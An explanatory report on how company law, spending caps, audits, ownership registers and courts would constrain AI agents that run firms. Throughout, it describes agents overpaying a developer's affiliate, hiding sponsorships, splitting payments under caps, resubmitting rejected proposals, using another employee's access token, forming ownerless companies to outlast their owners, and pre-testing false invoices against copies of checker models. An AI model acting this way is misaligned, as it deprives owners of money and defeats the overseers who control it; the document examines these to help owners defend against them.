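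A Clearway Energy shareholder accused the company of overpaying its majority owner for an asset connected to a wind project in Idaho, then challenged the new law. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*). Shareholders of Delaware companies now depend more on the independence of a few directors and less on a judge's view of the price.

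Djankov and colleagues scored 72 countries on the obstacles that James would face. Britain came third and Italy 35th. Countries with higher scores had larger stock markets relative to their economies. Buyers in these countries also paid a smaller premium for controlling stakes, which suggests that control gave them fewer opportunities to take money from other shareholders. An increase of two standard deviations in the score for disclosure and approval before the deal was associated with a premium about nine percentage points lower, compared with an average premium of 11 percent. The NBER digest of the study, *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, reports the economists' conclusion that combining full disclosure with a vote of disinterested shareholders is an effective way to regulate large self-dealing transactions.

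Tougher fines and prison terms, by contrast, were not associated with better-developed stock markets. This is mildly encouraging for the owners of AI-run firms, because a shareholder vote can block a deal even if whoever proposed it does not fear prison. But the study compares countries at one point in time, and those with good rules on self-dealing may also have other good institutions. Switzerland had weak rules but a very valuable stock market. The economists also had no data on how often prosecutors used the criminal penalties.

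Creditors have their own remedy in fraudulent transfer law. In an American bankruptcy, the trustee who collects the company's assets can usually recover property that the company gave away or sold too cheaply in the previous two years. The trustee can do this by proving that the company meant to cheat its creditors. Alternatively, the trustee can prove that the company received much less than the property was worth and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result. This second test does not depend on motive, so it would work equally well if an AI agent had made the sale for reasons nobody could discover. However, it protects lenders and suppliers, and shareholders normally get nothing from it.

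### Decisions that judges leave alone

Under the business judgment rule, which protects decisions made without a conflict of interest, a judge presumes that the directors were well informed, acted in good faith and tried to serve the company. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a shareholder can rebut this presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the deal had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did. The board must then meet the much harder test of entire fairness.

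The rule exists for good reason, since judges are not obviously better than directors at choosing investments, and directors who could be sued over every failed project would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. But the rule makes the definition of an interest extremely important.

The Delaware General Assembly defines a material interest as a benefit, including an avoided loss, that does not go to the company or its shareholders generally. An AI agent that wants to enlarge the firm falls outside this definition both because it is not a person and because the company itself receives the assets that the agent wants to control.

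Directors who set their own pay are always interested parties. *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that a court will still review directors' pay for fairness unless disinterested shareholders have approved it. An agent that raises its own computing budget is in a similar position, but the company's accounts would record the increase as an ordinary operating expense.

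Delaware law does take some account of the wish to stay in control. The 2025 act leaves courts free to block devices meant to prevent a takeover or a change in the board. But replacing an AI agent changes neither the owners nor the directors, so an agent that made itself irreplaceable would probably escape this review as well.

### Human insiders who avoid the rules

Some human insiders already get around rules that apply only to deals between the firm and a connected party. *The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders*, a working draft by Bebchuk and Hamdani, describes "indirect tunneling", in which a controlling shareholder takes value from a company without any transaction between the two.

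One method uses an outsider. Suppose a controller owns 20 percent of a public company and 50 percent of a private one. A supplier gives the private company favorable terms worth 100, hoping for a reward. The controller then has the public company sign a contract with the supplier on which it loses 120. The controller gains 50 and loses 24, for a profit of 26, even though the two companies together are 20 worse off. The controller would profit as long as the public company lost less than 250. The controller and the supplier don't need an agreement, since the supplier only has to expect the reward.

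Something like the first half of this happened in Israel in 2012, when IDB Holdings, the company at the top of the country's largest business group, was in financial trouble but raised $83 million by selling shares and warrants. Underwriters who bought some of the shares later testified that the investment was unattractive in itself. They had hoped helping the group would bring them work on its future offerings. Bebchuk and Hamdani do not show that any group company repaid the favor, and they acknowledge there is no direct evidence of how common indirect tunneling is.

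A controller can also make one company pay for something that benefits the others. The IDB group bought the newspaper *Ma'ariv* through a company near the bottom of its ownership structure and lost more than $100 million in 15 months. Public investors bore most of the loss, while any political influence from the newspaper could have helped the whole group.

Bebchuk and Hamdani think widening the rules on self-dealing to cover these cases would be prohibitively expensive, because a company would have to check whether each of its trading partners had ever done business with any of the controller's other firms, and then send all such deals for special approval. They would rather legislators made insiders disclose their other significant businesses, or limited the size of business groups.

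An AI agent could do something similar if it ran several firms for different owners. It might place large orders through one shop and have the supplier give the resulting discount to another. An owner could guard against this by refusing to share an agent with related businesses, which would apply the limit on business groups on a small scale.

But indirect tunneling still requires a second business that benefits. An agent that keeps all the profit in one firm has no other business to disclose, so even the remedies Bebchuk and Hamdani prefer would miss it.

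### Three deals

Suppose an AI agent runs a printing company that has a human board and $500,000 in retained profit. The agent sells a printing press worth $200,000 for $100,000 to a shell company (one with no real business) that a director owns. It also signs a five-year contract for computing power with an affiliate of the developer that trained it, at $5,000 a month, when another provider would have charged $3,000. It uses all $500,000 of the retained profit to buy a rival printing company worth $300,000.

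| Deal | Owners' loss | Who gains on the firm's side | Rule that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the press | $100,000 | The director | Self-dealing rules, and fraudulent transfer law if the company is insolvent |
| Computing contract | $120,000 | Nobody in the company, but the agent's developer gains | Probably none in company law, unless the developer also controls the company |
| Purchase of the rival | $200,000 | Nobody | None, unless the board was grossly negligent |

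The rules apply to the sale of the press just as they would if a human manager had sold it. The director had a financial interest in the buyer and did not disclose it, so the protection for approved deals does not apply. Nobody could defend the price as fair, either. The director might have found the agent easier to persuade than a human manager, given that Opus 4.8 once paid a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced membership. That does not weaken the case against the director, although the shareholders first have to find out who owns the shell company.

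The purchase of the rival costs the owners the most, and they have the least protection against it. The agent has no interest in the purchase that the law recognizes, and the directors gain nothing from it. If the directors read a reasonable-looking report before approving the purchase, a court will almost certainly not intervene. Even if they were grossly negligent, the owners might recover nothing, because many Delaware companies have charters that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Fraudulent transfer law could help the creditors if the purchase made the company insolvent, but the owners would still bear their loss.

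A human empire builder would have had the same freedom, but other motives, such as a bonus tied to profit or a large shareholding, may hold a human manager back.

### The developer as an interested party

In the computing contract, the developer does have a financial motive. It shaped the agent that chose its affiliate, and the affiliate receives $120,000 more than a competitor would have charged. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because their influence over an agent is persistent, extensive and hard to see, though incomplete, even while the agent is supposed to be acting for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the same term to platform providers and advertisers.

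Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a smaller example. A user asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys it at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has an arrangement with that seller. The user is under budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent would break the duty of loyalty by doing this, because that duty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job.

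Company law does not handle the computing contract well. The developer is not a director or officer of the printing company. It would count as a controlling shareholder only if it held a majority of the votes, had a right to choose most of the board, or combined at least a third of the votes with power over management. A developer that owns no shares meets none of these conditions, even if its model makes every daily decision. Lee argues that agency law also currently lacks adequate tools for shadow principals, but would rather adapt the existing tools than abandon them.

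Even so, the developer's involvement makes the problem more familiar. A court can take a developer's money, its customers may leave, and the people who run it can go to prison for fraud. Many of the safeguards that may fail against an agent because they depend on motive therefore work against its developer, provided the owner can show that the developer was responsible.

It may be difficult to tell why the agent chose its developer's affiliate. The developer might have instructed the agent to favor the affiliate, or the agent might have picked up the preference in training without anybody intending it. The affiliate's service might also be worth the extra $2,000 a month because it works better with the agent. An owner could get some evidence by showing the agent the same two offers with the providers' names swapped. If the agent still picks the affiliate, price and quality are probably not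 the reason.

A weaker form of this conflict exists at Andon Market. Anthropic trains the model that runs the shop, and model providers generally earn more when a model uses more tokens. The shop's tokens already cost more than it takes in. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic trains its models to run up customers' bills, and Opus 5's attempts to save tokens in the vending trials are slight evidence against this. Even so, a human purchasing manager would normally have to disclose the connection if the company's biggest expense was buying from a former employer.

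Owners can restrict such deals themselves without waiting for the law to change. The 2025 act preserves the right to challenge deals that violate a company's own charter or bylaws, and Delaware law lets a charter limit the board's power to manage the business. The printing company could therefore amend its charter to require shareholder approval of any contract with the agent's developer, the company that hosts the agent or their affiliates. This rule would cover the computing contract without proof of what the agent or the developer intended. It would not cover the $450 purchase, because the seller was an unrelated company that had made a deal with the deployer. To cover that purchase, the owner would need the deployer to disclose its arrangements with sellers, and would have to trust the disclosure.

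### Caps and permissions

Other limits apply regardless of who gains from a transaction. Suppose the printing company's bank refuses any payment above $20,000 without a director's signature. The agent can then no longer buy the rival with a single payment, although no rule on self-dealing would have stopped the purchase.

The other two deals get past this cap. The computing contract costs only $5,000 a month, so the bank sees nothing unusual, even though the company has committed to pay $300,000. To catch it, the cap would have to count the whole commitment, so somebody would have to check contracts as well as payments. The sale of the press brings money into the account, so the company would need a separate limit on selling assets.

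An agent can also split a large payment. If the rival's owners accepted installments, the agent could pay them $500,000 in 26 payments of just under $20,000. A monthly limit of $60,000 on all unsigned payments would stretch the purchase over at least nine months and give the directors time to notice. It would also hinder legitimate business, such as buying $90,000 of paper before an election. Limits per supplier are less disruptive, but the agent can get around them by using several suppliers.

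Narrow permissions leave less room for this. The agent might have authority only to buy paper and ink from six named suppliers until the end of March. If the permission carries a digital signature, like the certificates in the A-corp proposal, a supplier can check it before accepting an order. But somebody has to write and update the permissions. When a seventh supplier offers cheaper paper, the agent has to wait for approval or pay the old price.

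Caps and permissions work regardless of the agent's motives only if the agent cannot get around the system that enforces them. An instruction not to spend more than $20,000 works only if the agent is willing to obey it. Even a technical barrier can fail if the agent can use somebody else's credentials, as Mythos 5 did when it submitted a code change with another employee's access token. The bank's limit is safer, as long as the agent cannot also access the director's signing key.

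### Acts beyond the agent's authority

The law has a version of a spending cap. An agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told it to do and whatever it reasonably understands to be necessary for the job. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 one would probably be within the agent's authority. If the agent spent $150, it would have to pay the extra $50 itself.

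An AI agent has no money to pay the $50, so either the principal or the courier has to bear the loss. If an agent had no authority to make a contract, the law can treat the contract as not binding on the principal, which would put the loss on the courier. This remedy doesn't depend on the agent's motive, and it would be powerful in the purchase of the rival because the company could refuse to pay.

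But courts also protect outsiders who were reasonably misled. If a company behaves as though its agent has authority, the company is usually bound by what the agent agrees to, whatever private instructions it gave the agent. Company law once voided contracts outside the purposes listed in a company's charter, but it has largely abandoned this rule because outsiders could not safely trade with companies whose contracts might be void.

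Signed permissions reduce this difficulty. A seller who could have checked that the agent's limit was $20,000 has a weak claim to have been misled about a $500,000 purchase. Sellers would then have to check permissions routinely, and some would charge more for the trouble or prefer to deal with humans.

Vague instructions are a bigger problem. Kolt considers an agent told by a user to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether the instruction contains implicit limits. Bottleneck Labs told Saul to grow the business as much as possible, which could arguably authorize buying a competitor. A court cannot treat the purchase as unauthorized if the owner's words permitted it, so this remedy mainly protects owners who set limits in advance.

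Clear limits also help prevent ordinary mistakes. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. An owner is unlikely to sue over a loss that small, but a $10 spending limit would have prevented the purchase.

### What a human signature adds

Requiring a signature for large deals lets a human judge them again, but people have limited time to review them. Suppose the printing company's agent proposes 400 transactions a week and five of them exceed $20,000. A director who reviews each of those five for half an hour needs two and a half hours. If the company lowered the threshold to $500 and 120 transactions exceeded it, the same care would take 60 hours. A director with only five hours could give each one two and a half minutes, and would probably start approving them by habit.

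An agent can also get a bad proposal approved by resubmitting it. Suppose a director has an 80 percent chance of rejecting the proposal each time it appears. If the agent submits ten versions and the director judges each one afresh, the chance that at least one gets through is about 89 percent. A director who recognized the proposal would be much more likely to stop it, so the company should require a list of the agent's earlier rejected requests, preferably compiled by other software.

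Delaware requires directors to be human, which ensures that a person is available to sign. But the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records. This is reasonable when honest employees keep the records. In the printing company, however, the agent may have kept the accounts, valued the rival and written the forecast that the directors read. It is unclear how far the protection extends to an AI agent's reports, but directors who relied on ordinary-looking accounts would have a good defense.

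The directors' signature adds little to the agent's decision if they rely on the agent's figures. They could instead pay an outside accountant to value the rival. If the valuation cost $10,000 and had a one in ten chance of preventing the $200,000 loss, it would save the owners $20,000 on average. But a $10,000 check would not be worth buying for a $25,000 order of paper, so the directors would still rely on the agent's figures for most of its decisions.

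## Testing havens, company registers and courts

A human insider who breaks the rules on self-dealing still has to keep the money from being found and recovered. An offshore haven can help if its registers hide who owns a company, its banks hold the proceeds discreetly and its courts refuse to enforce foreign judgments. If the director who bought the printing press at half price had registered the shell company in a haven, the shareholders might never have learned who owned it.

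The agent that spent the printing company's $500,000 on a rival had no use for a haven. The printing company owned the rival, the printing company's accounts recorded the purchase, and the owners knew where to find both businesses. An agent with other aims would have more reason to want a haven.

| Aim | Hiding who is behind a company | Keeping money outside the firm | Blocking the owners' claims |
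|---|---|---|---|
| Private wealth (human insider) | Needed | Needed | Needed if the insider has broken the law |
| The assigned target | Not needed | Not needed, because only the firm's results count | Not needed |
| Growth of the firm | Not needed | Not needed, because the money has to stay in the firm | Not needed if courts defer to managers |
| Control of the firm | Not needed | Not needed | Useful if the owners try to replace the agent |
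| More computing power | Useful if the owners refuse to pay for it | Useful if the owners refuse to pay for it | Useful if the owners refuse to pay for it |
| Operating after the owners have dismissed it | Needed | Needed | Needed |

An agent with moral objections might give the firm's money away, which would require a recipient but not a haven. If it sent $20,000 to an animal shelter, the owners would know who had received the money and could ask for it back.

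An agent that tried to outlast its owners would need the most: computers to run on, a way to pay for them, customers or suppliers willing to deal with it, and a legal identity for signing contracts. No agent in the business trials attempted this.

According to LoPucki, a program without a legal identity could lock up somebody's data and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it could not then lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pose as a human, but somebody might expose the false identity at any time, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. A company avoids this problem because people are used to companies sending a different representative each time.

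### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out how software might get its own limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners, called members, write its internal rules in a private operating agreement. The idea first appeared in Bayern (2014), *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. It rests on the principle that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides, which is stated more generally in Bayern (2016), *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*.

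*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. A founder forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which a particular piece of software determines the company's actions. The founder then transfers the software and its equipment to the company, and finally resigns. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, but no human inside it can overrule the software. Regulators and creditors can take it to court like any other company.

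The legal writer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would let the company survive the founder's resignation. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company without members stops being an LLC. Scherer also thinks judges would reject the result as absurd, even if a statute's wording allowed it.

Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's detailed rules, and that New York's rules describe situations in which an LLC with no members continues. Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for finding a first member. A model law that several states have followed allows 90 days without members and lets the operating agreement change that period. Even a dissolved LLC continues to exist while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

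These replies show that LLCs without members are conceivable. But the model law's drafters had in mind "shelf" companies, which somebody forms in advance and keeps until a buyer needs one. A judge could accept a company waiting for its first member but reject one designed never to have any. LoPucki, who regards the idea as dangerous, also questions Bayern's reading of the statutes.

The dispute matters less because a founder can get almost the same result without an empty membership list. The founder could form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. LoPucki accepts that this would work. The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, most of them strangers to one another, in which any decision to interfere with the software needs 990 votes. If the founder pays 20 members to vote no every time, the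 others can cast at most 980 votes in favor.

None of these methods lets an agent take a firm without its owners' consent. Skyfall would have to resign from its own companies before Steve could run them without an owner. An agent could instead form a new company and move the owners' money into it, but if the owners could find that company, they could sue it for the money.

### Why one permissive country may be enough

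LoPucki argues that governments would struggle to stop such companies because of the problems of dispersion, mobility and detection.

Dispersion means that many countries offer suitable types of company. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including Germany, China and the Cayman Islands. All required at least one member or shareholder, but another company could fill that role. Five required a human representative, though the law appeared to give that person much independent authority only in Switzerland and China. Elsewhere, the software could hire a nominee director, someone who is listed as director but follows instructions. Some nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

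Delaware's rule that directors must be human also protects owners less than it appears to, because a company's charter can do away with the board. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter put an LLC in charge instead of a board. Delaware approved the charter, later accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. Owners who rely on a human board to approve large deals should make sure the charter keeps one.

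Mobility means that a company can change the law that governs it without moving its staff or equipment, for example by merging into a foreign company or by selling its assets to one and dissolving. Six of the eight jurisdictions allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one such method, and only China and Japan allowed none. Most countries then apply the law of the place of registration to how a company is organized. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to let a British-registered company do all its business there, even though this avoided Denmark's stricter minimum capital rules. If a country required AI-run firms to hold more capital, they could avoid the requirement in the same way, by registering abroad.

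Detection is hard because the official owner of a company may be another company in a country that keeps no ownership records. LoPucki cites an experiment in which J. C. Sharman and other researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman opened an account for a Nevada company at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driver's license with an old address.

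The experiments are more than a decade old, and banks and company agents may check more carefully now. The experiments also show only that a person can get an anonymous company and sometimes a bank account. A program that obtained both would still have to earn enough money to cover its expenses.

### Registers that expect a human name

Governments have tried to deal with anonymous companies by asking them to name their beneficial owners. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. If a director's holding company owns the firm that bought the printing press, the register should list the director. This would give the printing company's shareholders, or a prosecutor, the link they need between the director and the buyer.

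The definition does not allow for a chain that ends in software. LoPucki nevertheless thinks disclosure would be the best way to find such companies, because each would have to report that it had no human controller or name a false one. Investigators of ordinary financial crime say that front men usually confess when the police question them.

For the AI-run businesses that exist now, a register would correctly list the people behind Andon Labs or Skyfall as the owners. That would be of little use to them, because they already know they own the businesses and the register would not show which decisions they have left to Luna or Steve.

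The Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, distinguishes four cases. In the first two, a person might use AI to invent a false owner or to register companies in bulk. A human remains in control, so the problems resemble those that nominees and shelf companies already cause. In the third, a person registers a company and leaves all control of it to AI. In the fourth, somebody asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to form companies and run them.

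A company with a complicated ownership structure can still have a human beneficial owner. If John arranges for two companies to own each other but still signs their contracts and manages their bank accounts, he is the beneficial owner. The Tax Justice Network would also count a person who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another as a beneficial owner, because the program only carries out that person's instructions. The test of control fails when the AI makes decisions that not even its developers can predict. A founder with no technical knowledge who only paid for the service might have no real influence over the company.

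The proposed solution is to count anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Registers would then have to collect information about assets, bank accounts and payments as well as passports. The Tax Justice Network suggests that at least one of these people could also be liable for harm the company causes.

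This would work well against someone who hides behind an AI and collects the profits, but poorly against an agent that retains all of a firm's profit. Such an agent pays no dividends, so the register might list nobody as benefiting. If the register listed the owners because they had a right to dividends, it would name the people the agent was depriving of their money, and the liability rule could make them pay for the agent's conduct as well.

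In the United States, most companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners to the federal government. In 2018 LoPucki expected a disclosure bill to fail, but Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted American companies and American owners through an interim rule. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule making the exemption permanent and a plan to delete the information Americans had already supplied. The rule took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

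Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on October 27 to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law by exempting nearly every company that Congress meant to cover.

Foreign companies covered by the law must still report their foreign owners. Under the current rule, an agent or a dishonest director who wanted to avoid telling FinCEN who was behind a company would therefore do better to form it in Delaware than in a traditional offshore haven.

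### Banks, computing power and customers

Registering a company does not give it the money to pay for electricity. LoPucki acknowledges that a government can seize assets a foreign company keeps in its territory and set conditions for doing business there. Governments have seldom used these powers to regulate how foreign companies are run. American states, for instance, mostly ask them to identify themselves, name a local agent to receive legal papers, and pay a fee. But the government of a large market could demand much more, and a company that wanted to sell there would have to comply regardless of where it was registered.

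Banks already have to tie transactions to identifiable people. Sellers of computing power could do the same by dealing only with the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, which must have identifiable human owners. This would shut out any agent without such an owner.

Online shops and services are another point of control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that the ordinary design of internet commerce already limits what a rogue agent can do. An agent usually acts by sending requests through an API, a software interface that defines which requests another company's system will accept. A hotel's system might accept a request to book a room with a valid payment card and reject everything else. The agent cannot argue with the system as it might with a clerk. Desai and Riedl consider these limits arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human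 agents.

An API that screens requests can block a forbidden one, but it won't necessarily detect a permitted request from the wrong customer. If an agent without owners uses a valid card to book an ordinary hotel room, nothing in the request would make the hotel's system refuse it. The API can therefore stop such agents only if somebody has checked who is behind the account.

The number of sellers also matters. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning software-run companies. If they decide independently, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one will allow them, and one is enough. If only two providers sold the computing power an agent needs, and each had a 90 percent chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one would serve the agent would be 19 percent. An agent that needs both a company and computing power would have about a 12 percent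 chance of getting both.

These numbers are only an illustration of why an agent that can easily register a company may still be unable to run it. The agent can choose the most lenient of many registries, but it also needs everything else a business requires. This obstacle disappears if those other things are also easy to find. With ten sellers of computing power instead of two, the agent would again have a 65 percent chance of finding a willing one.

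Some agents could avoid the chokepoints. Bayern observed in 2014 that Bitcoin allows software to do business without a bank. LoPucki adds that a simple program running a vending business might need only a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and could pay people online to stock the machines. Limits on computing power would do little to stop such a program but would matter more for an advanced agent that could adapt when its business changed.

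However, the checks do nothing about an agent that stays inside its owners' firm. The bookshop has a real owner, a legitimate bank account and a paid subscription to a model provider. If the agent uses the shop's cash to open a second branch that loses money, every bank and supplier involved will find the paperwork in order.

### Corrupt courts and ordinary ones

An insider who has openly stolen from a firm would lose before an honest judge, so they need a judge who takes bribes, a government that tells judges what to decide, or a country whose courts ignore foreign judgments. An AI agent that wants the firm to grow instead needs courts that enforce contracts, protect the firm's property and leave business decisions to managers, as good commercial courts generally do under the business judgment rule.

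Ordinary courts are also reluctant to dissolve functioning companies. Bayern cites a Delaware judge who called dissolution an extreme remedy, granted sparingly, and a New York court that called it drastic. Judges worry about destroying a productive business and about taking sides between members who may be equally to blame.

Courts may be just as reluctant to undo completed deals. Bayern imagines an LLC under a robot's control that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the LLC. If the neighbors or the seller sued, it is hard to see what a court should order, since the seller has received the agreed price and the neighbors have lost nothing. A business might have completed millions of transactions by the time anyone complained.

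The example is persuasive partly because nobody in it loses anything. If the robot had bought the house with $350,000 taken without authority from its owners' account, the owners would have an obvious reason to sue and a sum to claim. Courts would probably be much less tolerant of an agent that had taken its starting capital from somebody else.

Cleaning up corrupt courts is therefore a strong measure against human insiders but does little to restrain growth-seeking agents. Reliable courts might even help such an agent, because a seller of specialized machinery is more willing to sign a long contract that it expects a judge to enforce. But the owners also need reliable courts, because if they dismiss the agent and a bank or supplier refuses to hand over the firm's accounts, only a court can make it do so.

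### Which measures carry over

Measures against secrecy still protect the owners of an AI-run firm from the people around it. A director, supplier or developer who uses the agent to enrich themselves needs to hide the money, just as earlier insiders did. A register of beneficial owners or an exchange of bank records between countries can help expose such a person, but somebody has to use the information to bring a claim or stop a payment.

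The most useful measures against an agent that tries to operate without its owners are those that cut off what it needs, such as freezing its accounts or refusing to rent it computers. These measures do not depend on the agent's motives, but somebody must notice the agent and find its accounts before it copies itself elsewhere or moves the money.

Owners can make such an escape harder by denying the agent permission to form companies, open accounts or rent computing power from new suppliers. As with spending caps, an instruction alone would not be enough, so owners could have the bank and the computing provider confirm any new account through a channel the agent cannot reach.

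## Testing audits, disclosure and informers

Owners can freeze an account or sue over a bad sale only if they know something has gone wrong. In an ordinary company, they might find out from the annual audit, a form listing a director's outside interests, or a bookkeeper who speaks up. These checks all developed to catch human insiders, who leave particular kinds of evidence.

### What an AI agent would leave behind

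| What investigators look for | Typical human case | Would an AI agent's misconduct leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets that are missing or never existed | Stock that an employee has stolen | Yes, if the agent invented stock or sent money out of the firm |
| False accounts | Sales recorded early to earn a bonus | Yes, if a false figure helps the agent meet its target |
| Deals with connected parties | A contract for a spouse's company | Rarely, because the agent has no family, though its developer may have affiliates |
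| Unexplained personal wealth | A house that the manager's salary could not have paid for | No |
| A colleague willing to report | A bookkeeper who noticed odd payments | Only if a person or another agent saw the conduct and reported it |

Some audit checks can reveal false entries regardless of who made them or why. If the accounts list 4,000 books in a stockroom and an auditor counts 3,100, the auditor has found a problem. An AI agent with a sales target might record January's orders in December, and auditors already look for this by comparing invoices with delivery dates.

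Motive matters more when auditors decide what to check. They can't examine every entry, so they focus on figures that a manager has a reason to falsify, such as the one that determines the manager's bonus. An AI agent's nearest equivalent to a bonus plan is its instructions, which an auditor can read in full. An auditor who knew that Bottleneck Labs had told Saul to grow the business as much as possible would have checked the user count closely.

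Looking for private gain could mislead an investigator. If the printing company's owners found no relative, secret account or new house behind the purchase of the rival, they might conclude that the loss was an honest mistake, even though the purchase was the most expensive of the agent's three deals.

### Accurate accounts and retained profit

Auditors check whether a firm's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, not whether the firm should have paid its profit to the owners.

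Suppose an agent keeps $2 million in a company's bank account when the business needs only $500,000. The bank pays 3 percent interest, while the owners pay 8 percent on their own debts. The spare $1.5 million therefore costs them $75,000 a year. The auditor confirms the balance with the bank and approves the accounts, which list the $45,000 of interest on the spare cash as income.

An audit has a better chance of exposing a bad acquisition. When a company pays $500,000 for a business worth $300,000, accountants usually record much of the difference as goodwill, an asset equal to the price paid above the value of the identifiable property. The company has to write goodwill down if the business is worth less than its recorded value, so a skeptical auditor could make the printing company report a loss on its rival. But the valuation depends on forecasts of the rival's profits, which the agent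 may have written, and the audit comes after the company has spent the money.

Accurate accounts are still useful to the owners because they show how much profit the company has retained. If it has retained $1 million over four years and its yearly profit has risen by $20,000, the retained money is earning about 2 percent. An auditor wouldn't normally calculate that return unless the owners asked.

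### Asking the agent

Disclosure rules work on human insiders because people generally know what they own and risk punishment for hiding it. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfill a duty of disclosure in the same way, because they lack the introspective access it requires. A purchasing agent whose training had left it with a preference for one supplier might report no conflict of interest because its instructions and files mentioned none.

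Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models that gave shopping recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from the user. They used omission and slanted framing rather than explicit lies, so a rule against false statements would not have helped.

Asking an agent to explain a past decision is not much better. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that such explanations are typically produced after the fact. The supervisor also hasn't seen the information the agent worked from, because each agent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once). The paper is mainly about AI supervisors that delegate to other AI agents, but a human owner has the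 same difficulty.

Owners would do better to demand disclosure from the developer and the deployer, which the law can punish for lying.

### Why auditors and informers do their work

Human auditors have a reason to please the company they audit, because it usually pays their fee, but an accounting firm that approves false accounts may lose its other clients. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the fraud at Enron had come to light and too late to help Enron's shareholders.

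An AI auditor has no career to lose, but its developer has a reputation and would probably guard it well if auditing software were its only business. If the developer had also trained the firm's AI manager, however, a damning audit would embarrass the developer itself.

Human informers risk losing their jobs, but may act out of conscience, fear of sharing the blame, or a desire for money. In large cases the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects. An AI agent that works alongside a misbehaving one has no salary to protect and probably no use for a reward. The owner can instruct it to report what it sees, which costs less than a reward but only works if the agent follows the instruction.

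An AI agent might also report too much. Suppose it reviews 10,000 transactions, of which 10 are fraudulent, and reports 90 percent of the fraudulent ones and 1 percent of the honest ones. The owner receives 9 justified reports and about 100 false alarms. Checking them all takes more than 54 hours at half an hour each. Human informers raise fewer false alarms because speaking up is dangerous, but the danger also silences people who are right.

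Human staff can still inform on an AI manager, and laws that protect informers still help them. A clerk at Andon Market could tell Andon Labs that Luna keeps ordering candles nobody buys. But if other agents handled the purchasing and bookkeeping, humans might never see the invoices.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose a company has two AI checkers, each of which misses one false invoice in five. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 25. If they are copies of one model and miss the same invoices, together they still miss one in five.

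Most real pairs would fall somewhere between the two. If each checker misses a share *p* of false invoices, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation (*ρ*) | False invoices that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 20 |

A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. The original checker misses 20 of every 100 false invoices, and a second copy of it would miss the same 20. A checker that misses 40 in 100, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, would on average miss only 8 of those 20.

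Owners can estimate the correlation between checkers' misses by planting false invoices. If they plant 50 and each of two checkers misses 10, they would expect about two misses in common if the checkers were independent. Eight in common would mean a correlation of 0.75. This test probably underestimates how many of a dishonest agent's false invoices the checkers would miss, because the agent could do more than the owners to make them convincing. If it ran on the same model as the checkers, it could show each invoice to a copy of itself and submit only those that passed.

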